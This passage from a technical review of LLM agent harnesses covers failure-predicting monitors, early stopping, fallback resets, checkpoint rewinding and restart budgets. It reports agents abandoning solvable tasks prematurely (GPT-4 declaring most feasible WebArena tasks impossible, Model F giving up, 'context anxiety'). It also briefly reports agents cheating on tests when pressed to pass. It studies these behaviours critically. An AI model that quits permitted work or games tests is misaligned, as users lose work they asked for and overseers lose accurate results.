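Four failures and four successes make 16 pairs, and a tie counts as half a correct ranking. Monitor A correctly ranks the nine pairs that compare a failure on the hard task with a success on the easy one. It ties on the six pairs within a task and gets the last pair wrong, so it scores (9 + 3)/16 = 0.75. Monitor B ranks all six within-task pairs and the last pair correctly but ties on the other nine, so it scores 11.5/16 = 0.72. Monitor A therefore has the higher pooled AUC, even though it ignores the run.

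In general, if *w* is the share of pairs that come from the same task and agent,

pooled AUC = *w* × within-task AUC + (1 − *w*) × AUC on all other pairs

In the example, *w* is 6/16. In the study's main collections of runs it was below 0.0007, because a benchmark with hundreds of tasks has far more pairs across tasks than within them. Within-task accuracy therefore has almost no effect on the pooled score.

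The next table shows the results for about 80,000 SWE-agent runs using three Llama 3 models. The last row is for a predictor that uses only the agent's failure rate on each task and nothing from the current run.

| Information used | Pooled AUC | Within-task AUC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 steps | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 steps | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 steps | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 steps | 0.75 | 0.65 |
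| Failure rate of the task only | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Some predictive signal remains when the task is held constant, and it grows as the run goes on. But on 67,000 runs by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, within-task AUC stayed at about 0.50, which is chance level, for the first 20 steps. Across 17 models in a third collection, within-task AUC tended to fall as the models got better, from 0.83 for the weakest to below 0.50 for the two strongest. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that better agents are harder to monitor and also fail less often.

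Existing monitors did no better early in a run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt the state-machine method and matched its published AUC on complete SWE-agent runs, but the rebuilt monitor's within-task AUC after one step was 0.51. They also found that testing a monitor at a percentage of a run, such as 25%, inflates its score, because that cutoff depends on the run's final length, which nobody knows during the run. The rebuilt monitor scored 0.63 at the 25% point but 0.57 after a fixed number of steps that covered a similar amount of the run.

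Classifiers trained on the internal activations of two open models on SWE-bench averaged 0.51 within tasks. This casts doubt on how much of the early signal that Ruan and colleagues found was about the run itself. They kept their training and test tasks separate, which prevents a monitor from memorising particular tasks but not from learning what hard tasks look like in general. The comparison isn't exact, since Ruan and colleagues used smaller models, and their tasks were games and shopping.

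The question is open for StopLoss and AgentStop. Their tests had each agent attempt each task once, so there are no successes and failures on the same task to compare.

### When recognising hard tasks is enough

A monitor that only recognises hard tasks can still save money. If an agent fails a task 95% of the time, stopping any attempt at it usually makes financial sense. But the developer could often make that decision more cheaply before the run starts, or send the task to a stronger model. A monitor is useful for this mainly when the difficulty becomes clear only after the agent has looked at the code or the website.

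Knowing which tasks are hard is most useful when many tasks share one budget. In a simulation based on recorded runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues gave an agent two million tokens to solve as many SWE-bench tasks as it could. The agent solved 53 when it took the tasks in turn, and about 167 when it started with those that offered the best chance of success per token, judged by another model's success rates. The ranking also relied on the agent's average token use on each task, which a developer wouldn't know for new tasks. The method gains by putting off the hard tasks, so it doesn't help a user who needs one of them done.

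On 250 of the tasks, a similar ranking solved an average of 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks with a monitor based on the state-machine method than without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Using artificial monitors of known accuracy, the researchers estimated that early stopping would start to help at a within-task AUC of 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. The early monitors they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55. The required accuracy is so high partly because the ranking already avoids most of the runs that would fail.

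Task difficulty also matters when an agent gets many attempts at each task and keeps the best result. Cutting short every attempt at a hopeless task loses nothing, and a false abort on a solvable one costs an attempt rather than the task. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GainCtrl*, built a monitor for this situation that predicts how much a run could still improve on the best score so far. For a history *h*, a best score *r* and a final score *Y*, the expected gain is

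*g*(*h*, *r*) = E[max(*Y* − *r*, 0) | *h*]

If the agent already has a score of 0.8 and the current run is equally likely to end at 0.4 or 1.0, the expected gain is half of 0.2, or 0.1. The harness stops the run when the predicted gain is no higher than a threshold. Zhao and colleagues used a separate group of tasks to choose the threshold that saved the most tokens while lowering average quality by no more than a set share.

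With GPT-6 Luna, up to 15 attempts per task and an allowed loss of 2%, the monitor saved 45% of tokens on science tasks in a text game, 51% on household tasks and 68% on online shopping. It kept about 98–99% of the quality of running every attempt to the end. The savings may come largely from recognising hard tasks, since the study doesn't measure that ability separately. On new tasks, the loss sometimes exceeded the 2% limit. For example, it was 4.5% on online shopping with the small model Qwen3.5-4B.

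## Premature abandonment of solvable tasks

A developer can reduce a monitor's false aborts by raising its threshold, but an agent that decides for itself when to quit has no threshold to adjust. Its decision can depend on a single sentence in the prompt.

### One sentence in GPT-4's prompt

An early demonstration comes from *WebArena* (2023), a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of a shop, a forum and other websites. Because 36 of the tasks are infeasible, the prompt told the agent to stop if it believed a task was impossible. With this instruction, GPT-4 declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. *WebArena* then tested GPT-4 again without the instruction.

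| GPT-4's prompt | Feasible tasks solved | Infeasible tasks recognised | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the instruction | 67 of 776 (8.6%) | 28 of 36 (77.8%) | 11.7% |
| Without it | 101 of 776 (13.0%) | 16 of 36 (44.4%) | 14.4% |

Removing one sentence increased the number of feasible tasks solved by half, but GPT-4 then missed most of the infeasible ones.

GPT-4 called about 426 feasible tasks impossible when it had the instruction, but it solved only 34 more without the instruction, so it probably would have failed most of the 426 anyway.

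The instruction doesn't have to have this effect. People given largely the same guidelines completed 78.2% of the tasks they attempted. Some newer agents also avoid the error on comparable tasks. Kumar and colleagues' feasibility gate, for example, didn't refuse any feasible desktop task. Other recent models still quit too soon, as GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna did on LongPuzzleBench puzzles.

### How a benchmark can reward quitting

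An agent that answered "impossible" to every WebArena task without opening a page would score 4.4%. One of the agents tested in the study, based on Google's text-bison-001, scored about 5%.

Credit for infeasible tasks can also make a change look more useful than it is. Adding the instruction to GPT-3.5's prompt raised its overall success from 6.16% to 8.75%, but its ability to do things on websites hardly changed, because 18 of the 21 extra tasks it got right were infeasible.

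If *q* is the share of infeasible tasks in a benchmark, *s* the success rate on feasible tasks and *d* the share of infeasible tasks the agent recognises, then

overall success = (1 − *q*) × *s* + *q* × *d*

An agent that always quits has *s* = 0 and *d* = 1, so it scores *q*. For GPT-4, the exit instruction lowered *s* by 4.4 percentage points and raised *d* by 33.3 points. By the same formula, it would improve the overall score only if more than about 12% of the tasks were infeasible. In WebArena, 4.4% of tasks are infeasible. This calculation gives a correct refusal the same weight as a completed task, which few users would accept.

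Reporting *s* and *d* separately solves most of the problem, because readers can apply their own weights. AgentAbstain goes further by scoring matched pairs, so an agent that always quits scores zero. Neither method separates quitting from other failures on feasible tasks, so a benchmark should also report how often the agent quit feasible tasks.

### One model that gave up and one that looped

Few studies report both quitting and looping. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports both for two openly released models, called Model E and Model F. Government AI safety institutes and similar bodies from several countries took part in the exercise. In its cybersecurity part, agents had to find a hidden string by breaking into a system or decoding a file. They made ten attempts at each of 79 tasks from the InterCode benchmark and 40 harder ones from Cybench.

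The researchers counted a run as abandoned if the agent called a "give up" tool or said that it couldn't proceed. They recorded a repetitive action when the agent called the same tool with identical arguments for at least three turns in a row. They classed reasoning as "stagnant" if two consecutive reasoning steps had a Jaccard similarity, a measure of text overlap, above 75%.

| | Model E | Model F |
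|---|---|---|
| Failed runs that the agent abandoned | under 10% | about 40% |
| Runs with a repetitive action | 28.9% | 12.4% |
| Runs with stagnant reasoning | 55.3% | 3.6% |
| Failed Cybench runs that reached the token limit | about 81% | about 19% |

Model F often gave up, though not in most of its failed runs. Model E usually kept going until it ran out of tokens, and doubling its limit from 2.5 to 5 million produced almost no additional successes.

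That doesn't show that Model F was right to quit, since Model E spent many of its extra tokens repeating itself. On InterCode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not others, so many of its failures were on tasks it could solve. Some of the abandoned runs might therefore have succeeded, but nobody tested this by letting them continue.

The two behaviours can also occur in the same run. Seah and colleagues found that repetition often seemed to trigger Model F's decision to give up. In one transcript, an agent announced that it was giving up because the system didn't respond to its tool calls, then repeated the announcement word for word on the next turn.

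### An exit that is too easy to take

Agents may also quit more readily when they can ask for help. *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took tasks that agents could do and introduced faults into the user's request, such as a missing date or a false assumption. Seven models attempted the faulty tasks with and without the option of asking a simulated user for clarification.

On database and operating-system tasks, the option raised every model's success rate for every type of fault. The results were very different on tasks that required calls to online services. The table gives success rates on those tasks, averaged over the four types of fault.

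| Model | Without the option | With the option |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 64.1% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 62.0% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3 | 61.5% | 26.2% |
| Llama 4 | 58.9% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 47.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40.9% | 38.6% |

Three models account for nearly all of the drop, although Bao and colleagues describe it as universal. They propose that the option encouraged agents to abandon tasks after errors they could have worked around. Their evidence is two runs of one two-part task. In both runs, the first service returned "No result found". The agent without the option moved on to the second part and succeeded, while the agent with the option gave up immediately, without asking the user anything.

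A single pair can't show how often this happened. Bao and colleagues found a second problem, which may explain more of the drop. In another pair, the agent's tool calls were valid without the option, but with it they had missing quotation marks and mismatched brackets, so the service couldn't read them. A fall from 59% to 5% looks more like the result of a formatting fault that affects almost every task than of many decisions to quit. With the option, Llama 4's failed runs lasted about one round or less on average, which fits either explanation.

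### One error mistaken for a final answer

In the two-part task, the agent treated one empty result as the end of the whole task. Faulty test environments can lead to the same mistake. Seah and colleagues searched the InterCode transcripts for signs of faults, such as timeouts and unavailable files, and found them in 40% of Model F's failed runs and 13% of Model E's. In one task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py". This caused four of ten attempts to fail, although listing the folder revealed the right name.

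The keyword search doesn't prove that these faults caused the failures. The tasks were still solvable in other ways, and Model F might have quit for other reasons. But an agent that gives up after an error like this is judging the whole task by a problem with one file or service.

An agent can also give up a good method while continuing with the task. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu et al., 2026) describes an agent using GLM-5.2 that tried to restore damaged images with a strong pretrained model. The program hung, and the agent concluded that the model was too slow for its hardware. In fact, processes left over from programs the agent had killed were causing the hang. The agent identified this cause at one point, but still switched to a weaker model and got a worse result.

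### One stage mistaken for the whole task

Long tasks give an agent more places to stop. Fei and colleagues tested eight combinations of model and harness on the same 100 research tasks. Each agent had to form a hypothesis, search the literature, run experiments, analyse the results, write a report and review it, with no human involved.

In one run, Qwen3.7-Max stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds, although it had run into no obstacle. It had finished the first stage, writing a hypothesis and a way to test it, and then announced that it was "Ready for your next instruction", as if a person would ask for the next stage.

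In another run, the same model started a set of solar forecasting programs, said it would check the results later, and asked the absent user what to focus on next. The harness treated this message as the end of the run and killed the programs. Claude Sonnet 5 made a similar mistake on a heart-ultrasound task. It started training a model and ended its turn, relying on a scheduled wake-up that never came. It had tested its training setup carefully, but it submitted no predictions.

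Fei and colleagues used an AI judge to look for 45 kinds of failure in the 800 runs. The judge flagged premature termination in 129 runs (16.1%) and persistence with a dead-end approach in 162 (20.2%). These rates are approximate because both labels depend on judging the agent's reasoning, and Fei and colleagues are less confident in labels of that kind. They define premature termination as giving up at the first sign of difficulty, but their main example is the 65-second run, in which the agent met no difficulty. The 129 runs therefore probably include several kinds of early stop.

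### A budget that seems nearly spent

An agent may also stop because it thinks it is running out of time or tokens. In one of the cybersecurity runs, the agent wrote that it was "running out of ideas and time" before giving up. The exercise limited tokens, but on InterCode only about 4% of Model F's runs and 22% of Model E's reached the limit.

There is less evidence for this cause than for the others. Fei and colleagues set fixed limits on time and tokens, and say that pressure from these limits may have contributed to early stops. They don't report how much of the budget remained when agents quit, which would help settle the question. In Nabi and colleagues' experiment with short repair tasks, stating the token budget in the prompt made little difference to success, but an agent has more reason to ration its effort on a task that takes hours. Some models also stop early as their context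 fills, which is one reason for a harness to clear it.

### Telling the agent to persist

The easiest countermeasure is to change the prompt. Seah and colleagues tried two prompts that asked for more explicit reasoning. The first lowered the share of failed runs that Model F abandoned from about 40% to between 30% and 33%. With the second, the share was between 27% and 43%, depending on the benchmark.

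Fewer abandoned runs didn't mean more solved tasks. Model F's success rate on InterCode was 56.5% with the original prompt, 55.6% with the first alternative and 50.8% with the second. These prompts asked the agent to reason step by step rather than to persist, so they only indirectly test the effect of telling an agent to persist. LongPuzzleBench told models directly that repeated failure was no reason to stop, and some still quit.

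Pressure to succeed can also lead an agent to cheat when the task is impossible. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 cheated far more often when given a loose prompt to pass all the tests. Developers who instruct an agent to persist should therefore also tell it what it must not do to finish.

### Asking for evidence or a second opinion

A harness can let the agent quit only if it names the obstacle and lists what it has tried. This would probably have helped in the two-part task, where the agent hadn't attempted the second part. It would have helped less in the image-restoration run, because that agent had measured running times as evidence but misinterpreted them. A better rule would also require the agent to run a test that could prove it wrong, such as rerunning the program after clearing the leftover processes.

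Gathering evidence takes extra calls, so a harness also needs a default for when the agent runs out of calls. Kumar and colleagues' gate, for example, treats the task as feasible in that case.

Adding a second check before an agent quits has had mixed results. Lu and colleagues' combined setup allowed an exit only when the agent and a separate check agreed on it. This helped Llama 3.1 70B on household tasks but not in the other four environments. The check used the same model as the agent, so both may have made the same mistakes. A different model might catch more of them, but it would add to the cost, and every wrongly rejected exit prolongs a hopeless run.

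### Sending the agent back to work

The harness can also reject an early stop, which is the most direct remedy for an agent that mistakes one stage for the whole task. Qwen3.7-Max stopped after 65 seconds of work, and a harness that checked for a final report could have prompted it to continue. This check is easy to automate because it only has to confirm that the required files exist.

Checking that the extra work is any good is harder. Fei and colleagues built a system of this kind for their own AI judge, which had to write a detailed analysis of each run. A script rejected analyses that were too short or listed too few problems, then started a new attempt with a list of what was wrong with the rejected analysis. The new attempt had to list at least five more problems than the last. Since an agent can meet this target by padding, the script also rejected repetitive text, and the prompt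 told the judge not to split one problem into three. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the system moved on to the next run. Fei and colleagues don't report how much the repeated attempts improved the analyses.

Sending an agent back to work can also encourage cheating, as it did when Zhong and colleagues let programming agents resubmit after failed tests. A harness can limit this by capping the number of times it sends an agent back and by basing its response on how the agent stopped. If the agent stops without finishing or giving a reason, the harness can tell it to continue. If the agent names a specific obstacle, the harness can pass the report to a person or a second model before telling the agent to continue.

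## Fallback resets: what is cleared and what is kept

An agent that is sent back to work still has the history and files it got stuck with. A harness can instead reset one or both. The developer has to decide in advance what triggers a reset, how many resets a run may use, and what information to keep.

### A failure state written into the program

One way to set these rules is to write the agent as a state machine. The program is always in one of a few named states. Each state has its own instructions for the model, and transition rules determine which state comes next.

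In *StateFlow*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built an early machine of this kind for answering questions from a database. The agent looks up the tables, writes a query, checks the result and submits it. If the database returns an error, the program moves to an Error state and prompts the model to look at the tables again. A counter caps the number of transitions, so the agent can't keep returning to the Error state. With GPT-4 Turbo, the machine answered 69.3% of the questions, compared with 60.2% for an ordinary agent loop, at about a quarter of the cost. Runs entered the Error state on 20% of the hardest questions and 9% of the easy ones.

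A state machine can also send work back to an earlier state. *MetaAgent* (Zhang, Liu and Xiao, 2025) describes systems in which the run returns to the programming state when testing finds a missing feature. If an agent's output meets none of the conditions for leaving a state, the agent stays there and gets feedback. A run that exceeds the cap on transitions counts as a failed task.

*HEXIS* (WorldBuilder013 and Li, 2026) automatically generates such machines from skills, documents that tell an agent how to do one kind of task. Each working state calls the model or a tool, stores the result in named variables, and takes the first outgoing transition whose condition is true. If the call fails or the program can't read the output, the run goes to a fallback state. Every loop has a counter with a limit and an exit, and the whole run has a step limit.

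Their state machine for multiple-choice mathematics questions has 12 states. The agent chooses a letter, writes it to a file, reads the file back and checks that the letters match. After four failed attempts to write or read the file, the run goes to the fallback state. After two failed checks, it ends with a report that marks the answer as unverified. The check confirms only that the file contains the letter the agent chose, which may be the wrong answer.

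The machines raised success in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 16.2 percentage points over giving the model the skill as text. Little of this gain can have come from the fallback state, because only four of 280 runs with one of the models reached it, and two of those ended up following the original document without the machine.

More of the gain comes from having the program enforce the machine's transitions. When WorldBuilder013 and Li instead gave the model a written description of the machine and left it to follow the transitions itself, success was 16.8 points lower. A limit on retries is therefore probably more reliable if the harness enforces it than if it is only written in the prompt.

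### Counting stalls, plans and resets

An error message is an easy trigger for a fallback, but a stuck agent may not produce one. *Magentic-One* (2024), a system in which a lead agent directs several others, counts stalls instead. In each round, the lead agent answers a fixed set of questions about progress and adds one to a counter if it detects a loop or a lack of progress. The agents have some room to recover from small errors, but once the counter exceeds two, the lead agent updates its list of facts and guesses and revises the plan, and all the agents clear their contexts.

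Microsoft maintains a current version in its Agent Framework. *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (Mattson, 2026) reports that it has been stable in Python and .NET since July 2026. According to Microsoft's documentation, the standard manager still follows the Magentic-One design. The sample code allows at most 10 rounds of collaboration, 3 rounds without progress and 2 plan resets.

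Nested limits like these multiply. Suppose a harness allows 10 actions per plan, 3 plans per start and 2 resets. Two resets give the agent three starts, so the run can take at most

10 × 3 × (2 + 1) = 90 actions

Writing the nine plans takes extra model calls, but their number also has a limit.

The bound depends on what each event does to the counters. A new plan sets the action counter back to zero, and a reset sets both the action counter and the plan counter back to zero. Nothing may lower the reset counter. If a reset cleared it too, the agent would always have two resets left and the run might never end.

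This mistake is easy to make when the counter is stored with what the reset clears. A count in the agent's context disappears when the harness clears the context, and a count in a workspace file returns to its old value when the harness restores the files. *STAR-PólyaMath* (2026), a system for solving mathematics problems, avoids this by having an ordinary program track the run in files that are kept whenever the system returns to an earlier step or makes a new plan.

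A recovery routine can also lift a limit deliberately. In one HEXIS run, a calculation loop used up its counter and the run went to the fallback state. The recovery program then set the counter back to zero and retried. When the loop reached its limit again, the program handed the task to the model with the original document. The run ended, but the loop had run for up to twice its stated limit. A harness can guard against this by also counting all actions with a counter that no reset or recovery routine can change.

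### Clearing the context

An agent that retries a task without a reset still has its earlier mistakes in context, so it may trust a wrong conclusion or copy a faulty command. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, calls this context contamination and models its effect on repeated attempts.

In the model, a task has *T* steps and an attempt succeeds only if every step does. Each step fails with probability *ε*₀ on the first attempt and *ε*₁ on every later attempt that has a failed one in its context. An attempt therefore succeeds with probability *p*₀ = (1 − *ε*₀)ᵀ in a clean context and *p*₁ = (1 − *ε*₁)ᵀ in a contaminated one. If the harness clears the context before each retry, the agent fails only if *K* clean attempts all fail, so

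P(success, clean) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)ᴷ

If the errors stay in context, only the first attempt is clean:

P(success, contaminated) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(1 − *p*₁)ᴷ⁻¹

For two or more attempts, clearing the context is better exactly when *p*₁ is below *p*₀. (The proof in the paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, but the result needs *p*₁ < *p*₀.)

Yang applies the model to a programming agent that solved 76.1% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on the first attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts. Three attempts, each with a cleared context, would solve 1 − 0.239³, or 98.6%. The second formula gives the observed 81.2% when *p*₁ is 0.113, since 1 − 0.239 × 0.887² = 0.812. Yang compares 98.6% with 81.2% and concludes that clearing the context would solve 21% more tasks in the same number of attempts.

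The 98.6% is calculated, not observed. Yang chose *p*₁ to match a single figure, so the close fit is not evidence for the model. The calculation also assumes that every task is equally hard and that a failure gives no information about the next attempt. If those assumptions are dropped, contamination is not needed to explain the same figures. For example, if the agent always solves 69.3% of the tasks, solves another 13.6% half the time and never solves the rest, clean attempts give success rates of 76.1% after one try and 81.2% after three.

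In Yang's data, two other agents made fresh attempts with nothing carried over. One agent's success rate rose from 33.2% after one attempt to 49.5% after five, and the other's rose from 26.8% to 44.1%. If the attempts were independent, the predicted rates after five would be 86.7% and 79.0%. Both agents fell about 35 points short, twice the shortfall Yang attributes to contamination. Yang attributes these larger shortfalls to differences in task difficulty, but the same differences could explain much or all of the smaller one.

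Clearing the context before every retry, as Yang recommends, can lower the chance of success, because *p*₁ can be higher than *p*₀. For example, an agent that has just read a useful error message may do better on its second attempt because the message is still in its context.

### Restoring the files as well

Clearing the context doesn't repair a file that the agent has overwritten. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer around the agent that saves a checkpoint of both the context and the files at every model call. An agent that judges its current path hopeless requests a list of checkpoints, picks one and writes a note about what went wrong. The layer restores the files and the context to that point, then adds the note to the context.

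They tested this on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks they built themselves. Each task has a hidden, ordered checklist of 5 to 12 requirements. When the agent submits its work, the feedback covers only the first unmet requirement. A run ends when the agent meets every requirement or fails the same one five times in a row.

The comparison covered two simpler strategies. In one, the agent continued from where it was. In the other, the harness restored the original files after every failed submission and started a new attempt with a history containing only notes on the earlier failures. The table gives success rates, including those for GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 command-line tasks.

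| | GPT-5.4, MettleBench | GPT-5.4 mini, MettleBench | GPT-5.4, Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 33.7% | 78.7% |
| Restart with notes | 78.0% | 43.1% | 70.8% |
| Rewind | 87.8% | 51.2% | 83.1% |

Rewinding did best each time, though with GPT-5.4 mini its lead over restarting could be due to chance. Restarting beat continuing on MettleBench, but on Terminal-Bench it solved seven fewer tasks than continuing did. Rewinding's lead over continuing was much smaller there, at four tasks.

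MettleBench may favour rewinding because many of its tasks involve operations that are hard to undo, such as deleting old versions of a project. Every task can still be solved without going back. The runs had no limit on steps or tokens, so the results don't show which strategy is best for a given budget.

One task shows what each strategy keeps and loses. The agent had to repair a software library for astronomical images and catalogue a set of files, six of which were deliberately malformed and had to stay unchanged. The agent that continued repaired the library, then ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting that overwrote the six files. It later made replacements, but they didn't match the originals, and it met nine of the ten requirements. For the agent that restarted, each restart restored the original files but also erased its repairs. After 26 restarts, it had met eight requirements.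 The agent that rewound made the same mistake, went back to just before it ran the catalogue program, and met all ten.

Zhuang and colleagues also compared the two methods from the same starting point. They took 50 runs in which continuing had failed and resumed each one twice from identical copies, asking the agent to try a different approach. Agents that could rewind completed 30% of these runs, compared with 8% for agents that could only continue, so most of the runs still failed even with rewinding.

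The study also removed one part of the method at a time. The table gives results for GPT-5.4 on MettleBench.

| Files | Context | Notes on the failure | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restored | Restored | Kept | 87.8% |
| Restored | Not restored | Kept | 65.9% |
| Restored | Restored | None | 51.2% |
| Not restored | Restored | Kept | 43.9% |
| Not restored (Continue) | Not restored | None | 62.2% |

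The second row is better evidence of context contamination than Yang's calculation, because leaving the failed work in the history lowered performance by 22 points. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, though, because the history also described edits that the restored files no longer contained.

Restoring the context without the files did worse than not resetting. The restored history ended before the agent's later edits, but those edits were still on disk. A harness that clears only the context should therefore give the agent the environment's current state or have it check that state before acting.

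### Getting back without a checkpoint

A harness can restore its own workspace, but it usually has no checkpoint for a live website or a company's software. There the agent has to return to an earlier state through its own actions, such as closing a menu or undoing an edit. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park et al., 2026) measured how much such recovery would help and how well agents do it.

To estimate the benefit, the researchers took 83 failed desktop runs by EvoCUA-32B, an open model trained to operate a computer. Another model identified the first wrong step in each run. The researchers then restored the desktop to various earlier points by replaying the recorded actions, and let the agent retry up to five times from each. Every starting point partway through the run worked better than the beginning, even one chosen at random from the steps before the error. The advantage was largest when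 the agent had few tries.

In the next experiment, Bang and colleagues stopped successful runs partway and had a copy of the same model deliberately make a wrong move. The agent then had to recover with no hint that anything was wrong. It counted as having recovered if the screen matched the one before the wrong move and replaying the rest of the original actions from there completed the task.

The first two columns of the table show how often agents recovered within 2 or 10 steps. The last two come from a separate test on full tasks, in which another model checked for errors and signaled when the agent should go back and to which point.

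| Model | Recovered within 2 steps | Recovered within 10 steps | Task success, no recovery | Task success, with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 6.4% | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 5.2% | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 5.3% | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% | 17.3% | 15.7% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 1.4% | 54.9% | 51.6% |

For the three general-purpose models, giving the agent more steps lowered the recovery rate. This suggests that the measure is flawed. If an agent corrects the mistake and continues the task, its screen no longer matches the earlier one, so the test counts it as a failure. The low rates show that agents rarely return to an earlier state unprompted, but not that they rarely fix their mistakes.

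Giving agents instructions to go back and a picture of the target screen raised their recovery rate by an average of 17.9 points, with the largest gains for the general-purpose models. Bang and colleagues suggest that heavy training on runs that only move forward has weakened the specialised models' ability to go back.

The effect on full tasks was small, with two models gaining slightly and two losing slightly. These differences may be due to chance, since there were only two runs per setting. An incomplete recovery can also cause new errors. In one case, a terminal window covered the document after the recovery, but the agent tried to scroll through a font menu that was no longer open.

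### What no reset undoes

No checkpoint can undo some effects of an agent's actions. AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace, so it doesn't undo the effects of network requests, calls to outside services or programs running elsewhere. Even inside the workspace, it doesn't restore everything. For example, it leaves password files as they are and doesn't always restore a project's version history.

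A reset cannot unsend an email. A payment may be refundable, but a refund is a new transaction that depends on the other party, and the original payment stays on record.

A reset can make this worse by removing the agent's knowledge of what it has done. Suppose an agent saves a checkpoint at step 5, pays for a flight at step 8 and gets stuck booking a hotel at step 12. If it goes back to step 5, its history contains no payment, so it may pay again. A payment at step 3 is safer, because the restored history still includes it. AgentRewind fills in that part of the history from its log without rerunning the commands. Some web agents instead return to a checkpoint by replaying earlier actions, which could repeat even the payment at step 3.

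Duplicates increase with the number of attempts. If every attempt begins with a payment and then has a 50% chance of completing the rest of the task, an agent allowed three attempts will make 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 payments on average. In the 90-action example, an agent that pays once under each plan could pay nine times.

The simplest protection against repeating an outside action is a log that survives every reset and that the agent must read before it acts. The harness should write an entry before sending each request and update it afterwards, so that a crash in between leaves a visibly unfinished entry. Many payment services also accept an idempotency key, a unique code that lets the service recognise a repeated request and ignore it. The harness must keep this key across the reset, because the service will treat a retry with a new key as a new purchase.

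Developers can also reduce the risk by having the agent delay irreversible actions until everything else is ready. Blocking risky actions automatically is harder. Zhuang and colleagues tested a small model that reviewed every action and rejected those it classified as unsafe. With GPT-5.4, success on MettleBench fell from 62.2% to 34.1%.

### What to carry over

A cold restart discards everything the agent learned from the failed attempt. With Reflexion, a method Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, the agent receives written feedback after each failure, and the harness stores it for later attempts. When Wu and colleagues added Reflexion to StateFlow on ALFWorld's household tasks, the success rate rose from 84.3% to 94.8% after six rounds. The extra attempts alone would probably have produced some of that gain.

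Experiments with AgentRewind give stronger evidence that notes matter. Without notes, success fell from 87.8% to 51.2%, below the 62.2% for agents that simply continued. An agent that returns to an earlier point with no record of the failure has the same information as before and is likely to make the same choice.

Notes did not help the agents in LongPuzzleBench, perhaps because the agents had to work out for themselves why they had failed, and got it wrong. On MettleBench, the test program reported which requirement the agent hadn't met.

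This suggests keeping recorded facts, such as test results, error messages and the log of outside actions, separate from the agent's explanations. An explanation like "the click didn't register" is a guess, and the next attempt should be able to reject it. Magentic-One's lead agent similarly keeps facts and educated guesses under separate headings and updates the guesses as information comes in.

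Notes can also grow until they fill the context that the reset was meant to clear. In the restart strategy on MettleBench, the harness added a block to the notes file after every failure. Each block contained the test program's feedback, the number of requirements met and a warning not to repeat fixes that hadn't worked. On the tasks with the most restarts, the file reached a few hundred lines. A harness could keep the file short by merging entries about the same failure.

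### Resets compared with summaries

Many harnesses shorten a long history by summarising it (compaction), and the same agent carries on. A context reset instead starts a new agent with an empty history and a handoff document that describes the work so far.

Both methods save tokens. In the earlier example, an agent has 2,000 tokens of instructions and adds 500 tokens per step. A run of 90 steps in one context sends about 2.18 million tokens. Splitting the run into nine contexts of ten steps reduces the total to 382,500. With caching at a tenth of the normal price, the two runs cost as much as about 260,000 and 91,000 uncached tokens. The handoff documents and any files the agent has to reread would reduce the saving.

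Anthropic compares compaction with resets in an engineering post on long-running applications. Compaction preserves continuity but doesn't give the agent a clean start. A reset does, but the handoff has to contain enough for the next agent to continue. Resets also make the harness more complicated and add tokens and delay to every run.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Anthropic calls this form of premature abandonment "context anxiety". Compaction alone didn't solve the problem, so the developers added resets to the harness.

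The same resets may be unnecessary for another model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses them as an example of how a harness's built-in assumptions about a model's weaknesses can become outdated, citing Anthropic's experience with the later Claude Opus 4.5. Testing a harness with and without its resets whenever the model changes would show whether the new model needs them.

A handoff document can leave out the same things as a summary. Chen and colleagues found that agents repeated a call far more often when a summary had removed the record of it, and a new agent with an incomplete handoff has even less information. The handoff should at least list the most recent actions and their results, along with anything the agent has sent, bought or deleted.

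Lighter methods may be enough if the only problem is that the history is long. A guide from Anthropic describes clearing old tool results, which often take up most of the context, and saving important information to a memory outside it. Both methods leave the agent's reasoning in place, so they won't help much if that reasoning is wrong.

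## Restarting compared with continuing under a fixed budget

A reset lets the agent start over, but the tokens it has already used still count toward the budget. If a run has a cap of 75,000 tokens and the harness restarts it after 20,000, the agent has 55,000 left for the new attempt and usually has to use some of them to reread the same files.

### The restart condition

Suppose the cap is *B* tokens and the run has used *t* of them. Let *C* be the probability that the present run succeeds with the remaining *B* − *t* tokens, and *R* the probability that a fresh attempt succeeds with the same amount. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, show that restarting is the better choice exactly when

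*R*(*B* − *t*) > *C*(*t*, *B* − *t*)

This assumes that resetting uses none of the budget and that a success is worth the same either way. Under these assumptions, a run with a 10% chance of success should continue if a fresh attempt would have only a 5% chance.

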